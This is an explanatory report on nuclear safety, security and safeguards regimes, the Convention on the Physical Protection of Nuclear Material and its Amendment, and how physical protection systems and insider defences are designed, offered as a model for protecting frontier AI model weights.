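# Nuclear security against theft and sabotage as a model for protecting AI systems

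## Safety, security and safeguards: three ways to control one technology

Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material and facilities against theft, sabotage and other deliberate harm. Governments pursue it alongside nuclear safety, which means preventing accidents, and safeguards, the international inspections meant to detect whether a state is turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. All three often concern the same building and the same fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna whose statute took effect in 1957, has a part in each. It issues guidance on safety and security, which states apply themselves, and its own staff carry out safeguards inspections.

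The differences between these tasks now matter for AI as well. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. The developer sets them through training, in which computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on a huge body of text and other data. Training is slow and expensive, but it produces a set of files, and anyone who has the files and enough computers can run the model without asking the developer. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The weights of these models would be useful to a rival company, a criminal group or a foreign government. Nuclear practice offers three ways to control something so dangerous and desirable, and their similar names make it easy to pick the wrong one.

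### What the terms mean

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines nuclear safety as "the achievement of proper operating conditions, prevention of accidents and mitigation of accident consequences", in order to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. It defines nuclear security as the prevention and detection of, and response to, "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve nuclear or other radioactive material, or related facilities and activities.

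The IAEA concedes that no exact line divides safety and security. Security deals with deliberate acts and safety with harm from radiation whatever its cause, so a saboteur who wrecks a reactor's cooling pumps creates work for both professions. Under the glossary, however, the IAEA's security guidance clearly does not cover securing material to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to more states.

That job belongs to safeguards, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes as the technical means by which the agency verifies that states are keeping the commitments in their agreements with it. The central offence is diversion. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, a state diverts material when it removes it from those activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors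 who find fuel missing do not also have to prove that the state took it to make a weapon.

### Who is the suspect, and who is responsible?

Nuclear safety specialists plan for events that nobody intends. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), written by an expert panel, lists these as earthquakes, floods, burst pipes, power cuts and honest mistakes. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails and install a spare, but security specialists face an attacker who studies the spare too and plans around it. According to the panel, the probabilistic techniques that are routine in safety are difficult to apply to security. Security planners therefore usually work from a fixed description of the attack.

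Safeguards are meant to detect diversion of nuclear material by the state itself. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives examples of how a state might hide a diversion: falsify records, interfere with the agency's cameras and seals, replace fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. Thieves could do some of this, but borrowing material from another site to deceive inspectors requires the cooperation of people in charge. Inspecting a state does not accuse it of cheating, but inspections would have little point if the agency could simply rely on the state's declarations.

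Definitions of nuclear security differ on who counts as an adversary. *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)* (Sanders, Pope and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Argonne National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy, limits security to misuse by "non-State elements" and names terrorism as the threat. The IAEA's definition refers to acts without specifying who commits them. On that wording, a foreign intelligence officer who steals fuel commits an unauthorised act just as a gang would. This reading is convenient for applying the idea to AI, but it needs testing.

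Responsibility for both safety and security rests entirely with the state where the facility stands, according to the IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface* (2021). Within the state, the operator, meaning the company or institute that runs the plant, carries the prime responsibility. The operator's share is smaller in security, because its engineers usually understand the reactor better than any ministry does but cannot know which armed groups are planning an attack. The state therefore draws up a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that the operator must be able to defeat, and takes on much of the defence against greater threats. According to the IAEA's panel, the state also checks the trustworthiness of staff, stands ready to reinforce the guards or retake the plant, and helps recover stolen material. Under safeguards, the state is itself subject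 to checks. It keeps accounts of its nuclear material, declares it and admits inspectors, and an outside body judges whether to accept its declarations.

### What outsiders learn, and what counts as failure

People who work on nuclear safety publish their mistakes so that operators elsewhere can avoid repeating them, and states have built a treaty around that habit. The Convention on Nuclear Safety was adopted in 1994 and came into force in 1996. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* lists 98 parties and describes the treaty as an incentive convention. Each party writes a national report on how it meets its obligations, which range from the regulator's powers, funding and staffing to emergency plans and reactor design. It then presents the report at a periodic review meeting and answers the other parties' questions (IAEA, 2024). Practising plant operators also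 review one another's installations on site. Participants are collegial and assume that the host wants to run a safe reactor and could use some advice.

None of this works if the host may be lying, and safeguards inspectors allow for that possibility. They compare the facility's records with the state's reports, weigh and measure fuel, take samples, check seals and review camera footage. The agency now tries to establish that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct, because in the 1990s it learned of undeclared material and activities at undeclared places in some countries with comprehensive agreements. Inspectors therefore see a good deal of sensitive information, while the public receives the agency's conclusions. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded that the items under safeguards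 in India, Israel and Pakistan had "remained in peaceful activities".

Security officers tell outsiders as little as they can, because a list of a site's weak points is as useful to a thief as to a reviewer. The IAEA's panel advised restricting such information to a small, select group. States have ways to reassure one another, such as confidential advisory visits by foreign experts (known as IPPAS), but nothing like the open questioning of national reports.

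A safety failure is an accident or other harmful exposure to radiation. A security failure occurs when a thief gets away with nuclear material or a saboteur reaches a plant's pumps. Safeguards inspectors are unarmed and guard nothing. They aim to deter states from diverting material by making early detection likely. If a government diverts fuel and the inspectors notice at once, they have done their job, even though the diversion is a serious problem for the world. Safeguards fail when inspectors miss a diversion or notice it too late for anyone to act.

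### Ten kilograms of uranium-235

Suppose a research reactor keeps its unused fuel in a locked store next to the reactor hall. The fuel contains highly enriched uranium, meaning at least 20 per cent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, the part that sustains a chain reaction most readily. The store holds a total of 10 kg of uranium-235.

How alarming that amount is depends on whether the person assessing it works in safety, security or safeguards. The two glossaries give the limits for security and safeguards. For safety, the European Nuclear Society's reference page *Critical mass* lists the smallest masses that can sustain a chain reaction, and FindLaw reproduces a United States rule on quantities too small to sustain one.

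| Uranium-235 | What the figure marks | Field | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 kg | Upper limit of what US rules count as too little for a critical mass | Safety | FindLaw |
| 0.784 kg | Smallest critical mass in a water solution with water around it | Safety | ENS |
| 5 kg | Start of Category I, the strictest protection category, for unirradiated material at 20 per cent enrichment or more | Security | IAEA |
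| 25 kg | One "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium | Safeguards | IAEA |
| 46.7 kg | Smallest critical mass as a bare metal sphere | Safety | ENS |

Could the store go critical by accident? Criticality is the point at which a chain reaction keeps itself going, and people standing nearby may receive a fatal dose of radiation within moments. Ten kilograms is about thirteen times the smallest critical mass in water and less than a quarter of the smallest critical mass for a bare metal sphere. Water makes the difference because it slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Real fuel elements are neither a solution nor a bare sphere, so neither figure settles the matter, and a specialist has to calculate what would happen with this fuel in these racks if a pipe burst or someone stacked two boxes together. The remedies are dull and effective: fixed spacing,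 a limit on the contents of each box, and racks that stay safe under water. (The review meetings of the Convention on Nuclear Safety would not take up this store, since the treaty covers civil power plants. A separate code of conduct deals with research reactors.)

Two people could probably carry off the fuel, and one determined person might manage it in several trips. At 90 per cent enrichment, the uranium would weigh about 11 kg, plus the metal around it. The store holds twice the amount at which Category I begins. Fuel that has already been in the reactor is harder to steal because it gives off so much radiation. The IAEA's table allows a state to place this fuel one category lower while the dose rate one metre from it, unshielded, stays above 1 gray per hour, which is enough to kill a person within several hours. The lower category no longer applies once the fuel's radiation has fallen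 to that level or below. It also assumes that radiation deters thieves, and the agency's panel on power plants doubted that it would deter attackers who were ready to die.

Inspectors care whether the state could divert the ten kilograms in this store, even though that is only 40 per cent of a significant quantity. The definition of diversion contains no minimum, and under the IAEA's glossary, removing a smaller amount at once may also count as "abrupt diversion" if it is a large part of the declared inventory, as the whole contents of a store could well be. A government could also take material from several stores. Three like this one would hold 30 kg, more than a significant quantity, which is why the agency plans its work around all of a country's nuclear activities.

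Whether the store is inspected also depends on the country it is in. In a country without nuclear weapons that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it is automatically subject to inspection. In one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, inspectors come only if the government has put the facility on its list of eligible sites and the agency has then selected it.

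The IAEA's glossary describes a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...", with allowance for losses in processing. It warns against confusing this with a critical mass, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, argues that people often mistake it for the least that a bomb requires. The agency plans inspections by combining the figure with an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components: seven to ten days for highly enriched metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds, and one to three months for irradiated fuel. These thresholds reflect budgets as well as physics. Moore points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium while the IAEA uses 8 kg, and that adopting the lower figure would make inspections about twice as frequent,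 at a cost that member states would fight over.

The 5 kg and 25 kg figures therefore differ because they serve different purposes. States use the first to decide how heavily to guard a room, and inspectorates use the second to help decide how often to return. A manager who treated 25 kg as the point where the danger starts would leave 10 kg of Category I material behind an ordinary lock.

### Where the regimes collide and where they help one another

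Safety and security place conflicting demands on the store's door. Safety staff want people to be able to leave quickly in a fire or a radiation alarm, and firefighters to be able to enter. Guards want barriers that slow an intruder down until help arrives, and a door that opens at a push from inside makes it easier for an insider to carry fuel out. The IAEA's panel used delay barriers as its example of a measure that can obstruct both evacuation and emergency access. It also gave the example of guards setting up a firing position with safety equipment in the line of fire.

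Safety and security also conflict over what to publish. A detailed safety analysis shows which combinations of failures would lead to a large release of radiation, so other engineers can learn from it, but a saboteur could use it as a set of instructions. The panel advised withholding such analyses, even though openness is the general rule in safety. Sanders and colleagues observe that safeguards add a further conflict, because inspectors need access to nuclear material, while safety and security staff both try to keep people away from it.

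Other measures serve two purposes at once. A reactor's containment building keeps radiation from escaping and also keeps attackers out. Backup safety systems, installed in case one fails, also force a saboteur to disable several targets. Material accounting, which means recording and measuring how much nuclear material is where, serves both security and safeguards. A careful stocktaking can reveal to the operator that an employee has been taking a little uranium home each month. Inspectors can compare the records with their own measurements to detect the same loss if the government took the uranium.

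Safeguards have limited benefits for security. An inventory reveals a theft after it has happened, so it cannot replace guards. An operator trusts its accounts because its own staff compiled them, but an inspector has to treat them as possibly false. The IAEA installs seals and cameras to catch a state diverting material, but they may also help expose a thief.

### The question for AI

Each of these arrangements produces some kind of assurance, meaning the grounds that one party gives another for believing that a duty is being met. Assurance always falls short of proof. The IAEA says of its own inspections that absolute assurance is not possible and that it aims for "credible assurances". The grounds differ with the relationship between the parties. A colleague may accept a frank report and some good answers, while a sceptic wants to count the fuel. Assurance is harder to give when one party's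 safety depends on another's security measures, because describing those measures in detail would weaken them.

Any of these relationships could apply to a frontier developer's weights. If the main worry is that well-meaning developers will make mistakes, they and their governments might do best to share reports and criticise one another's practice, as the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety do. If the worry is what the developer or its government will do with the model, outsiders would want inspectors who verify every claim themselves. If the worry is that somebody else will copy the files or tamper with them, the developer and the state look more like a reactor operator and its government, which are jointly responsible for keeping others out and reluctant to say how they do it. The uranium in the store needed all three kinds of attention, and an AI model may as well.

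## What the law on physical protection requires of states

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is the central treaty on nuclear security. Governments adopted it in Vienna on 26 October 1979, and it took effect on 8 February 1987, once twenty-one states had ratified it (formally agreed to be bound). The Centre for International Law's *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979) reproduces the original text, which deals mainly with material being moved between countries. A 2005 Amendment extended the duty of protection to material and facilities inside a country, but took effect only in 2016. States that have joined the Convention but not the Amendment are still bound by the original text.

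### The Convention of 1979

Under Article 2, the whole Convention applies to peaceful nuclear material "while in international nuclear transport". This covers the journey from the shipper's facility to the receiver's, including the drive to the port. Each state must ensure "as far as practicable" that material crossing its territory has the protection set out in an annex. It also may not export material until it has received assurances that the shipment will have this protection on the way. A country outside the Convention must therefore still promise protection if it wants to buy uranium from a member.

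The original Convention's rules on guarding peaceful nuclear material apply only during international transport, but Article 2 extends the criminal provisions, and the duties to help recover stolen material, to domestic use, storage and transport. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, summarises the Convention as not applying to peaceful material outside international transport, which is correct only for the rules on guarding. Every party must make it a crime to steal nuclear material, embezzle it, obtain it by fraud or demand it with threats. Parties must also criminalise threats to use the material to kill people, and any unlawful possession or use that causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage to property.

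Suppose an employee takes uranium from the research reactor's store described earlier and flees to another country that belongs to the Convention. If the circumstances warrant it, that country must detain him and notify the states that have jurisdiction. It must then extradite him or pass the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever and without undue delay", though this does not guarantee a conviction. If the two countries have no extradition treaty, they can use the Convention as one.

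His home government must also warn other states that seem to be affected as soon as possible, and any party it asks must help "to the maximum feasible extent". Yet the 1979 text did not require the government to guard the store. The preamble stresses the importance of protecting material at home, but the binding articles leave the matter to each state.

### Why 10 kg can fall into three categories

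The Convention's second annex sorts nuclear material into categories, and Category I material needs the strictest protection. These are the limits for material that has not been in a reactor, or that gives off little radiation. The uranium figures count only uranium-235.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g but less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
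| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg but less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 per cent | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg but less than 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent | None | None | 10 kg or more |

At 90 per cent enrichment, the 10 kg of uranium-235 in the reactor's store belongs in Category I. At 15 per cent, the same 10 kg is spread through about 67 kg of uranium and belongs in Category II. At 5 per cent, it is spread through 200 kg and belongs in Category III. A thief who takes the less enriched material has more to carry and would need an enrichment plant to make it suitable for a weapon. The limits for plutonium are lower because it needs no enrichment and a bomb takes less of it.

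Irradiation in a reactor can lower the category of highly enriched fuel, but it raises low-enriched fuel from Category III to a recommended Category II. This is because irradiation creates plutonium in the fuel, so the quantity of uranium alone is not enough to determine the category.

The first annex sets out what each category requires. When a shipment is stored along the way, Category III material needs only an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I, the state must also limit access to people it has determined to be trustworthy, and the guards must be in close contact with forces that can come to their aid. During transport, escorts must watch Category I material constantly. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, repeats these transport levels in its own rules.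 Protection is graded in this way because a single standard would either waste guards on ordinary reactor fuel or leave plutonium poorly defended.

### What the Amendment added

NTI traces the Amendment to the fear of large-scale terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The parties adopted it by consensus on 8 July 2005, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021). Under the full text, published in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009), each state must now "establish, implement and maintain an appropriate physical protection regime" for civilian nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction. The regime has to protect against theft and sabotage, find missing material quickly, and limit the harm from radiation if a saboteur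 succeeds. Sabotage here means a deliberate act that could endanger people or the environment through radiation, so arson at a plant counts only if the fire could lead to such a danger.

The state must pass laws, appoint an authority to carry them out, and apply twelve Fundamental Principles. In outline, these call for a regulator with enough money and power that is independent of anyone promoting nuclear energy, licenses and inspects operators, and can punish them. The operator has the prime responsibility for protecting its site, and everyone involved should treat security as part of the organisation's culture. The state bases its requirements on its current evaluation of the threat, applies the graded approach, and makes an attacker overcome several different layers of protection. Operators and authorities rehearse what they would do after a theft or sabotage and keep secret any information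 that would help an attacker.

The Amendment also extended the list of crimes to include smuggling nuclear material across a border, sabotaging a facility, and organising or knowingly assisting a group that does these things. A state can no longer refuse extradition solely because the accused had political motives. It may still refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is a pretext for persecution. If sabotage in one country is likely to spread radiation to others, that country must take steps to warn them.

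The Amendment took nearly eleven years to come into force, although nobody had blocked the text. Two-thirds of the Convention's parties had to ratify it first, and that threshold rose from about 75 states in 2005 to 102 in 2016 as more states joined the Convention. Governments also had to get the Amendment through their legislatures and, where necessary, change their criminal law. Britain had still not ratified it in July 2009, and the United States did so only in July 2015. NTI lists five ratifications or acceptances for 2014, then twelve between 10 February and 8 April 2016, around the time of the last nuclear security summit. Nicaragua was the 102nd state to join, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear security agreement to enter into force* reported, and the Amendment took effect on 8 May. Fifty parties to the Convention had yet to join it, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key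 security agreement enters into force*.

By December 2024 the Convention had 165 parties and the Amendment 137, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025). Both totals include Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Mongolia ratified the Amendment in April 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* gives a total of 138. On these figures, 27 parties to the Convention have no duty under it to guard their material at home.

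### What the treaty leaves out

No international inspector checks whether a state does what it promised. Each party must send its laws and regulations to the IAEA, which passes them to the other parties, but states do not always submit them. Oman, for example, accepted the Amendment in 2022 but, according to NTI, had not submitted its implementing legislation by February 2025. Under Article 6, a state may also withhold any information whose release would endanger its security or the protection of its material.

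An inspector would in any case have few standards to check a site against. The figures in the table describe material, and the Convention does not specify a minimum number of guards, how long a door must withstand a break-in, or what kind of attackers a site must be able to defeat. The protection levels for each category are fairly concrete, but under Article 2 they apply only to international transport. For domestic reactors and stores, the state must have an "appropriate" protection regime and apply the principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The IAEA's technical recommendations are more detailed, but the preamble recognises them as a source of guidance without making them binding.

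A government that protects its material badly faces no penalty. The principles call for "effective sanctions", but these are for the state to impose on its own operators. If one party accuses another of breaking the Convention, they must first try to settle the matter peacefully between themselves. If that fails, either may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. Parties can opt out of this last stage, and according to NTI, China, France, Israel and Pakistan are among those that have.

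Article 2 also excludes material "used or retained for military purposes" and any facility containing it, so the treaty does not cover nuclear weapons or the plutonium and uranium set aside for them. In the preamble, the parties say only that they understand that states protect such material stringently and will continue to do so.

The activities of armed forces during an armed conflict also "are not governed by this Convention", and neither are the official duties of a state's military at other times, so far as other international law governs them. The same article makes clear that this exclusion does not make an attack on a power plant lawful. The exclusion does not mention civilian intelligence services, so on the wording alone a spy who stole uranium would commit the same offence as anyone else. War is the more immediate problem. In the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3*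 (2026), member governments cited Ukraine and repeated their request for an IAEA paper on nuclear security guidance in armed conflict.

### Reviewing the treaty

Thirty-five parties to the original Convention attended its review conference in 1992 and unanimously supported the Convention, according to NTI. *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference* (Neakrase 2025) dates the conference to 1997, but 1992 fits the requirement to hold one five years after the Convention took effect.

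The first conference under the Amendment met in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, a year late because of the pandemic. Preparations had begun in 2018, and the parties spent much of that time debating who could attend. Delegates worked by theme instead of article by article, and they discussed how they would respond to a hypothetical security incident. Russia had invaded Ukraine a month earlier, and on the first day the American ambassador, Bonnie Jenkins, condemned its conduct at Ukrainian nuclear sites. Case Lackner (2024), in *How the next Conference of the Parties to the A/CPPNM can be*, writes that observers broadly judged the conference a success, largely because the parties agreed on a final document. That is a low standard for a review, but the invasion may have made agreement harder to reach.

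A further conference takes place only if a majority of the parties ask for one, and at least five years must pass between meetings. A majority asked in 2022, and the IAEA plans to hold the second conference from 5 to 9 April 2027. Neakrase, who works for NTI, wants regular conferences to become permanent. She wants states to use them to discuss their progress and difficulties, not as "a formal reporting or assessment exercise". She also suggests treating the text as adequate without amendment, because it is broad enough to cover drones, cyberattacks and AI. She has a point, since a duty to provide "appropriate" protection does not go out of date, but that breadth also makes it hard to show that a party has broken it.

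### Two other sources of law

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, including states that have joined neither the Convention nor its Amendment. States must not help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it illegal for such groups to make or acquire them. They must also account for, secure and physically protect the materials that could go into these weapons, and control their borders and exports. Neakrase calls the amended Convention the only binding international agreement that requires states to protect civilian nuclear material and facilities against theft or sabotage. She is right, since the resolution is not an agreement, but it did impose an overlapping duty to protect material, and it did not need ratification. Like the Amendment, it lets each state decide how strong the protection should be.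 A committee of the Council collects national reports and helps match states that need assistance with those that offer it, but it has no inspectors.

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005 and which took effect in 2007, deals mainly with crime. Its parties must punish anyone who possesses radioactive material or a nuclear device with intent to kill, seriously injure or cause substantial damage, and anyone who uses either or attacks a nuclear facility for those purposes. They must also prosecute or extradite suspects and exchange information to prevent attacks. The treaty covers more than the material in the table, including radioactive sources that cannot explode but could contaminate a street. It is not limited to civilian material, but it excludes the conduct of armed forces in armed conflict. On protection, it requires states only to make every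 effort to adopt appropriate measures, taking the IAEA's recommendations into account.

### Does national responsibility make the law weak?

The amended Convention provides that responsibility for physical protection within a state "rests entirely with that State". A critic can fairly object that this lets each government judge whether its own guards are good enough, even though a government that saves money on guards does not bear the whole risk. Uranium stolen in one country may be used in another.

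The usual defence of these terms is that states would not have accepted stricter ones, and there is good evidence for it. NTI attributes the narrow scope of the 1979 convention to governments' insistence that physical protection was a domestic matter. The looser terms also brought in countries that stricter ones might have kept away. Israel ratified the Amendment in 2012 and Pakistan in 2016, and neither has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Agreement has not become easier to reach. Neakrase notes that the IAEA's 2024 conference on nuclear security failed to produce a ministerial declaration by consensus, even though it would not have been a treaty.

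The long wait for the Amendment to take effect seems to reflect neglect more than resistance. The parties had adopted the text by consensus, and twelve states ratified it within two months in 2016.

National responsibility does not rule out outside scrutiny. States are also responsible for the safety of their reactors, yet under the Convention on Nuclear Safety they write reports and answer one another's questions. Security requires more secrecy, but Article 6 of the physical protection convention already lets a state withhold dangerous details. A government could report whether its regulator is independent, how often that regulator inspects, and whether operators rehearse their emergency plans, without telling a thief much. The Amendment could have required such reports. Nobody can know whether governments would have agreed to that in 2005, but reporting would have demanded much less of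 them than admitting inspectors.

The lack of a duty to answer to other states therefore seems a more serious weakness than leaving each state responsible for its own nuclear security. The Convention is much stricter about thieves, whom every party must prosecute or extradite. A similar treaty on AI model weights would oblige governments to regulate their developers and would leave thieves with fewer places to hide. But a worried government would learn very little from it about how well another country's developers were protecting their weights.

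## How protection is designed against thieves, saboteurs and insiders

The amended Convention requires each state to provide "appropriate" protection. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) explains how to decide what is appropriate at a given site. The state describes the attackers the site must withstand and ranks the things they might steal or destroy. The operator builds a system that can detect those attackers and stop them before they complete the theft or sabotage, and then tests it.

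The IAEA issued its first recommendations on physical protection in March 1972 (Lackner, *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, 2025). The 2011 text, which specialists cite as INFCIRC/225/Rev.5, is the fifth revision. The agency is now revising it for the first time in more than a decade (NTI, *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape*, 2026).

### Choosing the attackers and ranking the targets

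Police, intelligence services and the regulator begin with a threat assessment, in which they gather what they know about the number, aims, weapons and skills of people who might attack a nuclear site. The state then reduces this to the design basis threat, leaving out attackers who seem too unlikely to be worth planning for and those too strong for an operator's guards to stop. An invented example is six people with automatic rifles, explosives and a lorry, plus one employee who gives them the plans.

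The American regulator publishes an outline of its own version for power plants. The attackers it describes are well trained and willing to die, may come in several groups, and may have help from inside. The published rule does not give their number, because attackers who knew it could bring more people.

Engineers need a description like this because they can't decide how thick a wall should be without knowing what tools the attackers will have. (RAND, an American research institute, likewise grades the protection of AI model weights by the strongest attacker it should stop.) The description also determines the cost of protection. Each extra attacker may require more guards on every shift, so operators have a reason to argue for a short list. Lists also go out of date as new kinds of attack appear. NTI points to a cyberattack on India's Kudankulam power plant in 2019 and to attempted attacks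 on nuclear facilities in several regions by drones, which fences don't stop.

The graded approach then determines how much protection each target receives. For theft, the state uses the material categories in the Convention's annex, and Category I material belongs in an inner area within a guarded perimeter. For sabotage, the state decides how large a release of radiation is unacceptable, and engineers identify the equipment whose loss could cause such a release. They may find that wrecking one pump does no harm but wrecking it and two backups would melt the fuel. The rooms that hold such equipment become "vital areas", with their own barriers and alarms.

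A site needs both rankings because thieves and saboteurs want different things. For example, the radiation from used fuel deters thieves but could attract saboteurs.

### A race between intruders and guards

A protection system has to detect intruders, delay them and bring guards to intercept them. Detection requires both a sensor and a person who checks the alarm, usually on a camera, and calls the guards. Walls, locks and grilles delay the intruders. The response succeeds only if enough guards arrive before the intruders have finished.

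In a hypothetical example with invented figures, intruders want to steal the 10 kg of uranium-235 in a research reactor's store. They have to pass three sensors, and when they reach each one, they still need a certain amount of time to finish the theft.

| Sensor | Chance of catching them | Time they still need | Useful if guards need 4 minutes? | Useful if guards need 6 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
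| Fence | 50% | 8 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Door | 80% | 5 minutes | Yes | No |
| Vault | 90% | 1 minute | No | No |

If the guards need 4 minutes, an alarm at the fence or the door gives them enough time. The intruders succeed only if both sensors miss them, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the chance of timely detection is 0.9. The vault sensor is the best of the three, but it doesn't raise this chance, because guards responding to it would arrive three minutes after the theft. If the guards need 6 minutes, only the fence alarm comes early enough, and the chance of timely detection falls to 0.5.

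Counting all three sensors would give a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.99 that the intruders are eventually detected, but this could happen too late to stop them from leaving with the uranium.

The calculation also shows where to spend money. Suppose the guards need 6 minutes to respond, and the operator installs a steel grille just inside the door that takes intruders 90 seconds to cut. The door alarm now leaves the guards 6.5 minutes, and the chance of timely detection returns to 0.9. Putting the same grille between the fence and the door would achieve nothing here, because delay helps only after the alarm is raised, and the intruders would still need only 5 minutes once they reached the door. A perfect vault sensor would not help either, because the intruders reach the vault after the door, when even less time remains.

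The result depends on several assumptions. Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. If they win 80 per cent of the time, the system stops the intruders with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the guards take 4 minutes to arrive half the time and 6 minutes the other half, the chance of timely detection falls to 0.7. The calculation also treats the sensors as independent, so it is too optimistic if cutting one cable can disable both the fence and door sensors. Finally, it covers only one route. If intruders find an unmonitored delivery gate in the fence, only the door sensor can detect them, and the chance of timely detection is 0.8 when the guards take 4 minutes.

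Guards have less time to stop a saboteur than a thief. A saboteur succeeds once the explosives go off, but a thief still has to get out with the uranium, so guards who arrive late may be able to seal the exits.

Operators can measure many of these quantities. Staff can crawl past a sensor to see whether it detects them, time how long a crew takes to cut through a spare door, and test the guards with mock attacks.

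### What stops an employee with a pass?

An insider whose pass opens the outer gate and the store's door can go through both without setting off an alarm. If the vault sensor then detects him, he needs only one more minute and the guards are 4 minutes away, so the chance of timely detection is zero. If his pass opens the vault too, there may be no alarm. He can also choose which day to act and spread the theft over months.

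*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases nobody noticed the material leaving, so Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders took it then too. Sites have several defences against insiders, all of which have gaps.

**Vetting** means checking people's backgrounds before giving them access and repeating the checks later. It can miss a practised liar such as Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed lie detector tests while spying for Moscow. Other employees become criminals only after being hired. Loyal employees can also be coerced. In Northern Ireland in 2004, robbers kidnapped the families of two bank managers and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million.

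The bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together. Nuclear sites use the same **two-person rule**, under which nobody may be alone with the most sensitive material and each person must be able to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. The rule fails if the second person is not paying attention or is part of the plot. In 1998, a group of insiders tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from a Russian nuclear weapons facility. Yet many sites plan for only one insider, and Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

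**Separation of duties** divides a job so that nobody controls all of it. The worker who handles the uranium does not keep its records, and the person who prints passes does not decide who receives them. But somebody has to oversee the whole arrangement, and that person may be a spy. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who sold secrets to Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Guards pose a similar problem. They committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts in a database of crimes at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

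**Material accounting** reveals a theft only at the next stocktaking, and only if the loss is large enough to distinguish from measurement error. Operators therefore also seal containers and install radiation monitors at exits. Researchers who examined 120 types of seal found ways to defeat all of them in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections revealing it. A security expert from an American laboratory carried a radioactive sample through one company's exit monitor undetected three times out of five, although the company had been confident that the monitor would detect it.

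Even a poor monitor can help catch a thief who must pass it repeatedly. If it misses 60 per cent of the time and each trip is independent, the chance of making ten trips without an alarm is about 0.6 per cent (0.6^10). But insiders can choose when to make their trips. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, people leaving the vault had to pass two monitors. Every insider knew that the staff switched off the more sensitive one on Thursdays, because radioactive emissions from the building next door kept setting it off.

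**Behavioural reporting** relies on colleagues to pass on warning signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. None of them seems to have reported it, and in 2010 the authorities in Yemen arrested him for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Reporting a colleague takes effort and can cause trouble, and a manager may prefer to let a difficult employee move elsewhere. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, an American army base, his superiors had given him favourable reviews despite his openly violent opinions. He was about to transfer, after which they would no longer be responsible for him.

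More reporting would also produce more false alarms. One study of computer sabotage found that 97 per cent of the saboteurs had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand. But if a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 included one future saboteur, and 5 per cent of the innocent employees also behaved in ways that worried people, reporting every worrying employee would produce about 500 names, at most one of them the saboteur's. Managers can use the reports to decide who needs closer attention, but treating all 500 people as suspects would create much of the resentment they are trying to avoid.

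**Security culture** is the set of habits that determines whether people follow the rules when nobody is checking. General Eugene Habiger, once the US Department of Energy's head of security, told Bunn that good security was "20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture". The figures are rhetorical, but the other measures do depend on these habits. Outsiders find culture difficult to judge, since staff can behave well for the length of a visit. (Not all of them bother: American auditors photographed a propped-open security door at a Russian nuclear site on the very day they came.)

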